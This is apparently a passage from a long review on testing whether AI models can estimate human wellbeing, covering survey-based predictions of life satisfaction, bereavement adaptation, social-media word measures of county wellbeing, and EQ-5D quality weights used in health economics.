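Suppose a model rates a married man of 68 at 4.0, then at −2.0 six months after his wife's death and 1.0 five and a half years after it. His score is 6.0 points below its original level in the first year and 3.0 points below it later, so half of the effect remains. In the panel, essentially none of the effect remains. Even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval, satisfaction would be about 0.22 points below its old level, or 18% of the first-year loss. The model fails the test by making the same error as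 the newly widowed, who also expected half of the effect to remain.

If the model gave 3.9 for the last description, it would pass the test for widowhood. But it could do so by predicting that the effects of every misfortune fade, so the developer should also test it on disability, where 45% of the first-year effect remains after five years. An estimator needs a separate rate of adaptation for each event. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* suggests that people most often undervalue mental illness and chronic pain, because these are hard to adapt to and hard to imagine. Both would be good additions to the test.

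A description that mentions only the death leaves out the rest of the man's life, which is the mistake Levine and colleagues warn about. The developer could add his health, friends and grandchildren, and check how much the score changes. It would also make sense to score the years both separately and in a single prompt, since Marks and Vollberg found that language models rate outcomes quite differently when the outcomes are presented together.

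The descriptions should also begin several years before the event. Satisfaction is already 0.45 points lower in the year before a spouse's death and 0.54 points lower in the year before a disability, so a "before" description set in that year, such as one of a man nursing his dying wife, would make the effect look too small. Household income should stay the same in all the descriptions, because Odermatt and Stutzer controlled for it. Their estimate for unemployment therefore leaves out most of the harm from lost income, and an estimator that includes this harm should give a larger effect.

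These results may be in a current language model's training data, so the model could pass by reproducing them. Data from later years or another country would be a fairer test. Passing would still show only that the model predicts averages correctly, even though some widows recover in a year and others never do.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one in *LifeSentence*. They trained Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, on the lives of 52,485 people from the same German survey, and kept another 13,121 for testing. They wrote each life as a list of dated events, such as starting a job, marrying or becoming widowed. In one task, the model estimated a person's life satisfaction, income and health satisfaction over the years from only their events, age and gender. Around a medical diagnosis, average predicted life satisfaction dropped and then changed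 over time much as the actual average did.

The model was trained on this task with data from other people's lives, so it may have learned the drop directly from their answers. This is an example of anchoring on survey data, tested on new people from the same survey. It doesn't show whether a model that learned about wellbeing from ordinary text or scenario rankings would predict the drop correctly. Testing the original Mistral model on the same task would help answer this. The "diagnosis" category is also very broad, since it includes high blood pressure, cancer and difficulty climbing stairs, so a model could match the average while badly misjudging each one.

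Liu and colleagues could extend the comparison to the events that Odermatt and Stutzer studied, because their list of events includes widowhood, marriage and the end of a job. Developers of commercial chatbots would find this harder, because the survey's rules forbid passing individual records to unauthorised third parties, whereas Liu and colleagues ran everything on their university's own computers. But anyone can use the published averages, and a few dozen descriptions would be enough for a first test.

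## Language models predicting life satisfaction in 66 countries

A developer can also use survey answers to test a language model without training it on them. The model reads a description of a survey respondent and predicts how satisfied that person is with life, and the developer compares the prediction with the person's own answer. Two studies did this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and living conditions. In the earlier study, the language models did worse than ordinary regression. Neither study tested whether a model can predict the effects of an action.

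### From a profile to a score

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, picked 1,000 people at random from each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers to up to 46 questions, other than the one about life satisfaction, into a short profile. One profile describes a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34 who finished secondary school, works full-time, is in good health and rates the freedom she has in life at 7 out of 10. They then had each of four language models, all now old (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B), give a single life satisfaction score for each person based on the profile.

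The researchers measured accuracy by the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. GPT and LLaMA were off by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma, the least accurate, by 1.80. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression, which adds or subtracts a set number of points for each characteristic, to data from 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. It was off by 1.37 points on average.

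The regression had an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted to the real answers of about 50,000 people, while the language models had only what they had learned from ordinary text. But the result does show what survey data can add, since the profiles contained information about life satisfaction that the language models didn't use well, and regression, a very old statistical method, extracted more of it when fitted to people's own reports.

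### How small could the error be?

No method could eliminate the error, because people don't give the same answer every time. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 employed women in Texas the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The women's first and second answers about life satisfaction correlated at only 0.59, although few of their lives can have changed much in between.

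Suppose that each answer y is the sum of the person's underlying satisfaction y* and some unrelated noise e. If the noise is equally large on both occasions and independent between them, the correlation between the two answers is

r = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e))

So r is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Here it is 59%, and the other 41% is noise, which no description of a person can predict.

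This can be converted into points on the scale. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the actual answers in the 64 countries had a standard deviation of 2.28. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is 0.80 standard deviations, so someone who ignored the profiles and guessed the average for everyone would be off by about 0.80 × 2.28 = 1.82 points. Someone who knew everyone's underlying satisfaction would still be off by 0.80 × 2.28 × √0.41 = 1.17 points.

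| Method | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing the average for everyone | about 1.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Linear regression | 1.37 |
| Knowing everyone's underlying satisfaction | about 1.17 |

The regression covered about 70% of the distance between a blind guess and the best possible prediction, and GPT and LLaMA covered just under 40%. Gemma seems to have gained almost nothing from the profiles. However, its predictions averaged 6.0, while people's answers averaged 7.0. Adding one point to each prediction would cut its error to about 1.6, so it probably ranked people nearly as well as the other models and mainly got the level wrong. A few hundred real answers would be enough to correct that. (The researchers had asked the models for a score from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have pulled some predictions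 down.)

The 1.17 is only a rough limit. Krueger and Schkade's question offered four answers, from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied", and Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, found that finer scales are more reliable. About 4,000 Americans answered their questions twice, four weeks apart on average, and the correlation for a single life satisfaction question was about 0.67. Lucas and Donnellan, cited in *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, estimated an average reliability of 0.72 in four national panels. These figures would reduce the smallest possible error to 1.05 or 0.97 points. The limit for the World Values Survey may be lower still, because the large differences between countries add real variation that a sample from one Texas county lacks. However, retest correlations are too high if people remember and repeat their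 first answer.

A less noisy measure gives a developer a sharper test. The five-statement Satisfaction With Life Scale had a retest correlation of about 0.80 in the American panel. Asking a single question twice and averaging the answers also helps, raising the reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r), or from 0.59 to 0.74. Day reconstruction does about as well as the single question, even though people's days differ. In Krueger and Schkade's sample, the balance of positive and negative feelings over a day correlated at 0.64 with the balance two weeks later. The U-index correlated at only 0.50, probably because it reduces each episode to pleasant or unpleasant.

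### What machine learning gets from large surveys

Methods more powerful than regression get somewhat closer to the limit. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in answers that a method predicts among people whose data wasn't used to fit it. With standard characteristics such as age, income, health and marital status, regression reached an R² of 0.10 to 0.13. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, reached 0.13 to 0.14.

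Adding survey questions improved predictions far more than using a better algorithm. When Oparina and colleagues used nearly everything in the surveys, up to about 450 variables, gradient boosting reached an R² of 0.24 to 0.32. They take 0.59 as the upper limit for R², so their best result captures about half of what is predictable. With less data, a sophisticated algorithm may not help. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, a study of about 1,500 people, linear regression predicted life satisfaction better than the five other methods tested, with an R² of 0.13.

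The regression on the World Values Survey seems to have done better than any of these. Its average error of 1.37 points corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.4 if the errors are normally distributed. But its task was easier, because average satisfaction differs a lot between countries and the profiles included people's ratings of their own health and freedom. Oparina and colleagues left out subjective health and direct measures of wellbeing, such as satisfaction with particular parts of life.

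Much of the variation in life satisfaction that survey data don't predict presumably depends on things that questionnaires rarely cover. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention recent shocks such as divorce, bereavement or trauma. An AI adviser might have an advantage, since users may well tell it about such events.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Averaging over many people largely cancels out random errors, but not errors that recur for the same kind of person. In the 2025 study, the models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and smallest for those between 6 and 8. This matters because dissatisfied people are the ones a welfare estimator most needs to identify. The regression had the same problem to a lesser degree, and some of it is unavoidable, because it is rarely clear from a profile that someone rates their life a 2.

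Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted one regression to people's actual answers and another to each model's predictions, then compared the coefficients to see which characteristics the models misjudged. The models exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They tended to give education a strong positive effect, whereas in the survey it made little difference among people with the same income, health and marital status. The models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom.

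A model that underrates freedom may be less wrong about people's welfare than about their survey answers. Respondents rate their freedom immediately before their life satisfaction, both from 1 to 10, so people who favor high numbers or are in a good mood that day will tend to give high ratings to both. Part of the strong link between the two answers may therefore reflect how people respond to surveys rather than how freedom affects them.

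The models also flattened the differences between countries. Among people with similar characteristics, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly kept countries within half a point of the United States, and LLaMA kept them within 0.2. They put Mexico, Colombia and Peru level with the United States or below it, although people there report being considerably more satisfied. (Some of the real differences may come from how people in different countries use the scale.)

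Money is more strongly linked to satisfaction in less developed countries than in highly developed ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same link in both. If the link is causal, a program that used these predicted scores to choose where to send cash grants would undervalue grants to poor countries. Errors were also larger overall where incomes were lower and fewer people used the internet, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute to a lack of training text from those places. This may not fully explain the errors, because all the methods do worst with dissatisfied people, who are probably more common in poor countries.

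### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models rate a characteristic by how similar its description is to phrases about good or bad lives. Education, for example, often appears in texts about success. To test this, they invented characteristics that no real data could cover.

In one version, the researchers gave each model fabricated research papers in which people who listen to unicorn voices every day are 0.3 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives, and people who have a dinosaur companion are 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied. They then added one of seven statements to profiles of real people. The first was about unicorn voices and the last about a dinosaur companion. The five in between, which the fake papers didn't mention, moved gradually from one to the other and included hearing messages from mythical beings and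 keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

The predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA changed smoothly along the series of statements, whereas a model that used only the reported findings would have changed its predictions only for the first and last. When the fake papers reported the opposite effects, the slope reversed, and papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved so little that the shift could have been due to chance.

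Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on verbal similarity rather than an understanding of the concepts. Their experiment is good evidence that the models use verbal similarity, but weaker evidence that they lack understanding. Someone who believed the paper about unicorn voices might sensibly expect messages from other mythical beings to help too, and the researchers didn't give people the same task. Any welfare estimator also has to generalise from similar cases in situations it has no data on. This leads to mistakes when similar words describe situations with very different effects, such as being widowed last month and being widowed five years ago. The experiment can't measure how often such mistakes happen, because its invented characteristics have no true effects.

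The researchers also tried to correct one of Claude's errors by adding a fact to the prompt. Claude had rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so, when they were much less satisfied. The added sentence said that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa tends to be lower than in many other regions. Predictions for all four countries then fell below those for the United States, and the errors for the four countries shrank substantially, though a gap remained. But the errors also changed in Latin America and in other countries the sentence didn't mention, and the model gave different weights to individual characteristics.

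Correcting the scores afterwards would be cleaner. A developer could survey a few hundred people in Ethiopia and shift all the model's scores for Ethiopians by the average error, which would leave the scores for every other country unchanged.

### Newer models and the spread of their answers

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a larger test in September 2026 with six newer models. It included all 93,901 people, from 66 countries and territories, who had answered the survey's questions about life satisfaction and income. The models had to answer the life satisfaction question as each person most likely would, this time on the survey's own scale from 1 to 10. People had reported their household's income on a scale from 1 (lowest in their country) to 10 (highest).

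| Source | Rise in satisfaction per income step | Standard deviation within income groups | Reduction in spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's own answers | 0.217 | 2.17 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 | 24% |

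All six models predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied, and their estimates of the difference were fairly close to the real one. But their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did.

Even the best possible predictions would show some compression, because a profile contains only part of the relevant information. The best guess about someone is therefore usually closer to the average than their actual answer is. If a method makes the best possible use of the information it has, the spread of its predictions divided by the spread of the real answers equals the correlation between predictions and answers. With a correlation of 0.5, such a method would reduce the spread by 50%. GPT-4o mini's predictions in the 2025 study were close to this, with an estimated correlation of about 0.5 and a 44% reduction in spread.

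Even a method that reached the limit of √0.59, or 0.77, should compress the spread of answers by 23%. Gemini's 24% compression would be right only if its predictions were almost as accurate as that limit allows. It's more likely that Gemini gives too much weight to the profiles or varies its answers at random, so the model whose spread is closest to that of the real answers may not be the most accurate. Powdthavee found that regression also compresses the spread.

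The narrow spread is a problem when the predictions are used to count people who are doing badly. The models were broadly right about which income groups have the most people with scores of 3 or below, but they often got the number wrong. They did reproduce the greater variation in poor people's answers compared with those of people with higher incomes. In the lowest income group, the spread of real answers was 45% above the average for all groups. The spread of Claude's predictions for that group was 58% above Claude's own average, which was much smaller.

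Survey data can also have faults. For many people in Iraq, the recorded income step and life satisfaction score are nearly identical, which makes income look extraordinarily important there, and Powdthavee left Iraq out of the main comparison between countries.

Powdthavee doesn't report how close the predictions came to individual people's answers, so it's unclear whether the newer models got closer than the 1.57 points from 2025. Shuffling a model's predictions among people with the same income in the same country wouldn't change the figures in the table, even though nearly every prediction would then be matched to the wrong person.

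Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how accurately language models predict individuals' answers to other survey questions, including some about support for policies. They subtracted the average answer to each question and checked how well the models predicted each person's difference from that average. In a dataset where 2,058 people had answered some questions twice, about 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between occasions. GPT-4.1-mini, given a profile based on each person's earlier answers to other questions, predicted about 5%. In all four of the paper's datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model.

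Life satisfaction is probably easier to predict than most of those questions, because the profiles cover closely related matters such as money, work and freedom. But Ahn and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about anchoring, since an estimator trained on survey answers could do well on the questions in its training data and poorly on others. One model, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in 170 studies, predicted 7.6% of the differences between people in those studies but only 0.7% in new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without any such training, predicted 1.8% in the new studies.

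### Two results on income

The models in the 2025 study gave too little weight to income, while those in the 2026 study gave it slightly too much. But the studies measured different things. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared people who had different incomes but were otherwise similar. Powdthavee's figure of 0.217 comes from comparing richer and poorer people without adjusting for other differences, so it includes the effects of richer people's better health, education and jobs.

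Suppose each income step goes with 0.22 points of satisfaction, of which 0.15 comes from income itself and 0.07 from those other advantages. A model that assigns 0.10 to income and 0.15 to the other advantages would underrate income by the first method (0.10 against 0.15) and overrate it by the second (0.25 against 0.22). This fits the finding that the 2025 models exaggerated the effects of education, unemployment and poor health. It may not be the full explanation, because the models in the second study were newer and their profiles left out people's ratings of their own health. Applying the 2025 regression to the 2026 predictions would help show whether it is.

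Powdthavee also used profiles of 2,000 people to test how Claude Sonnet 5 uses income. In one experiment, the model predicted each person's life satisfaction ten times, once for every income step, with the rest of the profile unchanged. Its predictions rose by 0.154 points per step. This is about 60% of the 0.262-point rise per step in its predictions across different people, so the rest of that rise seems to come from characteristics correlated with income.

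In the other experiment, Powdthavee removed income from the profiles to see whether the model would still predict more varied satisfaction among poor people. The pattern hardly changed. Occupation, social class and past hardship evidently reveal enough about a person's circumstances. The pattern also persisted with Gemini and DeepSeek, though it became somewhat weaker.

### Predicting people and predicting changes

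Nobody has compared Claude's 0.154-point figure with what happened to people whose income actually rose, so it may not tell an adviser what raising someone's income would do. The edited profiles can also be unrealistic. A person who has often gone without food still has that line in their profile after moving to the highest income step, though a real increase in income would probably have ended the hunger. The 0.154 therefore leaves out benefits that come through better food, housing or health.

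The World Values Survey can't supply the missing comparison, because each person in the sample answered only once. Richer people differ from poorer people in many ways that a pay rise wouldn't change, and being satisfied with life may help people earn more. Krueger and Schkade note that income correlates with life satisfaction across people at any given time, but that studies have found that increases in income have a mainly temporary effect. A model that matched the survey's 0.217 points per income step exactly would predict that climbing three steps adds 0.65 points for as long as the person stays there, but the real gain could be smaller and could fade.

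Accurate predictions can even hide a badly wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose choir singers average 7.5 in life satisfaction and everyone else averages 7.0, but 0.4 of the difference exists only because healthy people are more likely to join. Joining then adds 0.1. A model given data on choir membership but not on health will predict best if it adds 0.5 for singers, which overstates the benefit of joining fivefold. Testing the model on more survey answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its predictions would be right on average for both groups.

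Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and suggest studying causes next. Powdthavee cites two studies on whether language models can predict the results of experiments. Li and Ji found that how realistic a model's simulated answers look is only weakly related to how well it estimates effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that models could rank treatments by their effects but misjudged the sizes of those effects. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the best of several free options, but an adviser that weighs benefits against costs, or one person's gain against another's loss, also needs the sizes.

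Data from real people can help correct such errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends statistical calibration, which uses responses from some human participants to adjust for the differences between simulated and real responses. Under explicit assumptions, this method gives valid estimates of effects that are more precise than those from an experiment that costs the same but uses only human participants.

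Randomised experiments would also be the most direct test of a welfare estimator. Suppose researchers choose 1,000 of 2,000 volunteers by lottery to receive a monthly grant, and ask all 2,000 about their life satisfaction a year later. The developer uses the model to predict each volunteer's life satisfaction from their profile before the lottery, once with the grant and once without. The developer then compares the average difference between the two predictions with the difference in average life satisfaction between the groups.

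Noise in individual answers matters much less in such a test. With a standard deviation of 2.28, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 1,000 is about 0.2 points. The experiment could therefore distinguish a model that predicts a gain of 0.1 from one that predicts 0.5. Developers could run a similar test now by adding the plant closures in the German panel to the life-event test.

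## Wellbeing read from text: word ratings against survey-trained models

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) tests whether survey answers make better labels than raters' opinions. It estimates the wellbeing of 1,208 American counties from their tweets, using some methods that rely on raters and others trained on survey answers. It then compares the estimates with a Gallup survey in which 1.73 million people placed their lives on the Cantril ladder and said whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day.

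### Two ways to score a county

Jaidka and colleagues had 1.29 billion tweets by 5.7 million people. The simplest way to score them is with a dictionary, a list of words that count as positive or negative. For one dictionary, LabMT, crowd workers rated about 10,000 common words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). A program then computes for each county

score = Σ f(w) × (v(w) − v̄)

where f(w) is how often word w occurs relative to other words, v(w) is its average rating and v̄ is the average rating of all the words. Another dictionary, LIWC, has a list of positive words that all count equally. Either way, nobody judges a whole tweet, let alone a person's life.

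The survey-trained methods learn the weights from people's answers. In one version, 2,143 Facebook users answered the ladder question and shared their posts. A program measured how much each user wrote about each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A regression then found the topic weights that best predicted the users' answers, and the researchers applied those weights to the counties' tweets.

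Another version is trained on the counties' survey averages instead of data from individuals. The researchers divided the counties into ten groups, trained a model on nine and used it to predict the tenth. They repeated this for each group, so every county's prediction came from a model trained without that county's survey results.

They also tested models trained on raters' judgments of whole posts. The correlations with the Gallup results were:

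| Method | Source of the weights | Life satisfaction | Happiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIWC positive words | Word list | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| LIWC without three words | Word list | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| LabMT | Ratings of single words | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| LabMT without 15 words | Ratings of single words | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| WWBP Affect | Ratings of whole posts | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Person-level model | Facebook users' survey answers | 0.39 | 0.23 |
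| County-level model | Other counties' survey averages | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Counties whose tweets scored as more positive on either dictionary, LIWC or LabMT, were less satisfied with life. The researchers removed "lol", "love" and "good" from both dictionaries, and also removed 12 pronouns, such as "me" and "you", from LabMT. The county-level model predicted sadness best, with a correlation of 0.64.

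Some word lists did better. LIWC's negative words had the expected negative correlation with life satisfaction (−0.32), and a list limited to less ambiguous positive words correlated at 0.22. But word lists have failed on Facebook too. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which Facebook users' average life satisfaction was higher in months when they wrote more negative words (a correlation of 0.72). The paper also describes an Austrian study that combined a word list with a language model, and whose estimates closely tracked newspaper readers' average daily mood for 20 days.

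The county-level model had an advantage because researchers trained and tested it on the same Gallup survey. The person-level model and the model trained on ratings of whole posts make a fairer comparison, since neither was trained on Gallup data. Of these two, the survey-trained person-level model does modestly better on life satisfaction (0.39 against 0.29) and no better on happiness.

Jaidka and colleagues also kept LIWC's word lists but used the county surveys to weight its 73 categories. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with life satisfaction, compared with −0.21 for the positive list alone. Part of that gain comes from using 73 categories instead of one, but the result shows that simple word counts contain a lot of information if the weights are right.

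### Why "love" points the wrong way

A few words dominate any word count. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that LIWC counted, so a county's score depended heavily on how often people there used them. People also use such words for many purposes. According to Jaidka and colleagues, "lol" can mark flirting, irony or sarcasm as well as amusement, but someone rating a word in isolation will probably think of its most obvious meaning.

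Ambiguity alone would only make the scores noisy. They correlate negatively with life satisfaction because the misleading words are more common in the South and Southeast and in poorer counties, where people are less satisfied for other reasons. The frequency of "love" correlated with a county's life satisfaction at −0.34, but at −0.03 after the researchers controlled for income and education.

In an invented example, 80% of people in a rich county are happy. Happy people there write "love" 3 times per 1,000 words and unhappy people write it twice, for an average of 2.8. In a poor county, where 60% are happy, the figures are 6 and 5, for an average of 5.6. Happy people write "love" more often than unhappy people in both counties, yet the less happy county gets twice the score.

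If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear when researchers compare people instead of counties, and it mostly does. Among 2,321 Facebook users, the correlation between the LIWC positive score and life satisfaction was 0.04, which is too weak to be useful but is not negative.

The dictionaries also produce the opposite error. Raters gave low scores to "taxes", "mortgage" and "deadline", but these words are more common in affluent counties, where more people own homes and have demanding jobs.

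### Markers of a good life and causes of one

A survey-trained model can learn that "taxes" and "mortgage" go with high life satisfaction. This helps it estimate how a county is doing, but would cause serious errors in estimating how an event affects someone's welfare. Suppose a model has learned that "penalty" is a good sign because prosperous people mention penalties more often. If an adviser uses it to score "you have to pay a tax penalty", the penalty may raise the score. Crowd workers who rate the word as unpleasant are right about this event, even though their rating would be a misleading predictor of a county's life satisfaction.

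A tweet is evidence about its author, while a scenario describes something that happens to a person. A model trained on survey answers learns which words satisfied people use, but those words may not describe what makes them satisfied. The choir singers are an example of the same problem, because their satisfaction comes mostly from their health.

The county-level model seems to have learned largely how well off each county is. An index of income and education alone correlated with life satisfaction at 0.59, almost as strongly as the model's predictions did. Jaidka and colleagues could also predict the index from the same tweets, with a correlation of 0.85. The person-level model's correlation with life satisfaction fell from 0.39 to 0.11 once they controlled for income and education. Tweets added more for happiness, which correlated at 0.35 with the index and 0.51 with the county-level model's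 predictions.

The learned weights also go out of date. In a smaller set of 373 counties, a model trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted life satisfaction in 2015 and 2016 at 0.47, compared with 0.54 for one trained on tweets from the later years. Kjell and colleagues expect such models to need retraining about every decade as word meanings change.

### From words to scenarios

Like the scenario rankings in ETHICS, the word ratings are made by crowd workers who judge a piece of language without knowing whose life it comes from, and a program turns their judgments into scores. The LabMT scores drew on 1.29 billion tweets and so had very little random error, but they tended to be lower where surveyed wellbeing was higher. Researchers had used LabMT for years to map happiness across American states and cities before a comparison with surveys showed how badly it could go wrong. Developers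 of scenario-trained estimators should also compare their estimates with surveys.

Word ratings also depend on who the raters are. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that LabMT's raters gave "conservative" a low score because people who do such work online tend to be young, educated and from liberal cities. The workers who ranked the ETHICS scenarios came from the same online marketplace.

But this reversal doesn't imply that scenario rankings are likely to be backwards. A scenario supplies the context that a single word lacks. The models trained on ratings of whole posts, which are much closer to scenario judgments than LabMT's word ratings are, had correlations in the right direction. The reversal also came from comparing regions with different incomes and ways of writing, a problem that doesn't arise when an adviser compares two options for the same person.

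The survey-trained models' success with counties is also hard to transfer to individuals, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the noise in their answers. The standard deviation of average ladder scores was only 0.17 points across counties, compared with 2.22 for the scores of individual Facebook users, so the variance between counties was less than 1% of the variance between people. When Jaidka and colleagues trained a model to predict individual users' life satisfaction from their posts, the correlation was 0.26. Scores from such models might help a statistics office monitor regions (Mexico's has built a prototype using tweets), but they are little use for identifying which residents need help.

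### Asking people to write about their lives

Predictions for individuals get much better when people write in answer to a question about their wellbeing. They can also answer more freely in their own words than on a questionnaire. *Beyond rating scales* reports that when researchers asked 100 people how they were feeling, only 13 used any of the words on a standard mood scale.

The same article cites an experiment with 608 people in which scores computed from written answers correlated at 0.85 with a questionnaire on harmony and at 0.80 with the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The second figure is nearly as high as the scale's correlation with itself when people fill it in twice (0.82 to 0.84). The participants said in ten words, and again in ordinary sentences, whether they were satisfied with their lives and whether they were in harmony. They then filled in the two questionnaires. The language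 model BERT turned the written answers into lists of numbers, and a regression learned to predict the questionnaire scores from them.

Context made a large difference here as well. Using only the sentences about satisfaction, BERT reached 0.74, while an older method that ignored word order reached 0.46. Unlike a dictionary of word ratings, BERT can distinguish the "great" in "I feel great" from the "great" in "a great loss".

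The upper limit on accuracy is the square root of the scale's reliability, or about 0.91, but the researchers used the reliability itself. People also wrote their answers and filled in the scales in one sitting, so a bad mood that day would have affected both.

The result is still impressive, but the task is quite different from estimating welfare. Someone who writes "I'm very satisfied, most of my expectations have been met" has already given the answer, and the model only has to convert it into a number. The correlation is lower when the text is less direct. *Predicting life satisfaction based on the emotion words in self-statement texts* (Song and Zhao, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.42 using the emotion words in people's statements about themselves. An AI adviser usually has to judge a situation from a description that doesn't say how satisfied the person is with it, so the lower figures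 are a better guide to what it could do.

Written answers may be most useful as a second kind of self-report for testing estimators. Hobbs and Ong (2023) argue in *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much as psychological traits* that a model trained to reproduce rating scales can also reproduce their biases. For example, respondents' habit of favouring high numbers exaggerates the link between self-rated wellbeing and personality.

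To avoid this, they used a language model that they hadn't trained on any wellbeing scale. The model estimated how likely each of 1,044 Americans' answers to "What do you do to make life go well?" was to be about thriving, struggling or suffering. The resulting score was much less closely related to self-rated personality than the usual scales were, but about as closely related to circumstances such as health, wealth and marriage. It also predicted who would die during the following years about as well as those scales did.

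The wording of the question may explain part of this, since people asked what they do will naturally write about exercise or family rather than their temperament. The scores were also rough. Two human raters' scores for the same texts correlated at 0.58, and the model's agreement with them was only 0.39.

### Meaning and autonomy

Researchers have also tried to measure the less settled parts of wellbeing from text. In *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text data*, Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 2,644 Facebook users how well words such as "purposeful", "happy" and "interesting" described their lives, then trained models to predict the answers from the users' posts. The predictions correlated with the answers at best 0.29 for meaning, 0.27 for happiness and 0.21 for psychological richness (having varied and interesting experiences).

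Age, gender, income and education alone predicted meaning at 0.26 and happiness at 0.23. Adding language did not significantly improve either prediction, but it did improve the prediction of richness, from 0.13 to 0.21. The model for meaning may not have learned much about meaning in particular. People's ratings of meaning and happiness correlated at 0.71, and the same topics, such as family, gratitude and religion, went with both a meaningful life and a happy one.

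Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, tested a broader measure of wellbeing that includes autonomy, purpose and personal growth. They gave 12 language models, all now old and none trained on the task, transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day in the COVID-19 lockdown. The best model's total scores correlated at 0.44 with the speakers' own questionnaire scores, and most of the models rated people's wellbeing much too low.

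Loweimi and colleagues got the correlation they emphasise, about 0.8, by leaving out the fifth to a quarter of speakers whose scores were predicted worst. Doing that would improve the results of almost any model, even one that guesses. They also compared only the total scores with the questionnaire, so a model could have reached 0.44 by detecting who sounded cheerful, without detecting autonomy at all.

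## Health states valued by the public and by patients' reported wellbeing

Health economists have argued for decades over whether to value an outcome by how people judge it when they imagine it or by how people living with it say they feel. The answer affects which treatments patients can get. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a new treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it adds, and the quality weights come from members of the public who imagine being ill.

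### From five answers to a QALY

The weights start from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire with one item each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version, patients choose one of three levels for each item. For mobility, the levels are no problems in walking about, some problems, and "confined to bed". Five items with three levels each give 3⁵, or 243, possible health states.

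Interviewers use a time trade-off to value a health state. They ask someone to imagine living in that state for ten years and then dying, and to say how many years in full health would be equally good. A person who answers 8.5 values the state at 8.5/10, or 0.85. People can rate a state as worse than being dead, which gives it a negative value.

For the first British weights, 2,997 people valued a selection of the states in the 1990s. The economist Paul Dolan fitted a regression to their answers to get a value for all 243:

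value = 1 − 0.081 − (deductions for the five dimensions) − 0.269 if any dimension is at its worst level

The deduction of 0.081 applies to every state except full health. Dolan lists the deductions in *Quality of life and patient benefit*. For example, a person might have some problems walking and with usual activities, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression, but no trouble with self-care. The value of this state is 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.036 − 0.123 − 0.071 = 0.620, so ten years in it amount to 6.2 QALYs.

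A treatment that removed every problem except the one with walking would raise the value to 0.850 and add 2.3 QALYs over the ten years. If the treatment cost £46,000, that would be £20,000 per QALY, below the threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE now uses.

Like the labels in ETHICS, these weights come mostly from people who have never been in the situation they are judging. But unlike pleasantness rankings, they have a zero and a unit, with 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, so a program can add them up over years and across people.

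### Trouble walking and depression

In the British formula, a person whose only problem is some difficulty walking has a value of 0.850, and a person whose only problem is moderate anxiety or depression has a value of 0.848. The public considered the two about equally bad.

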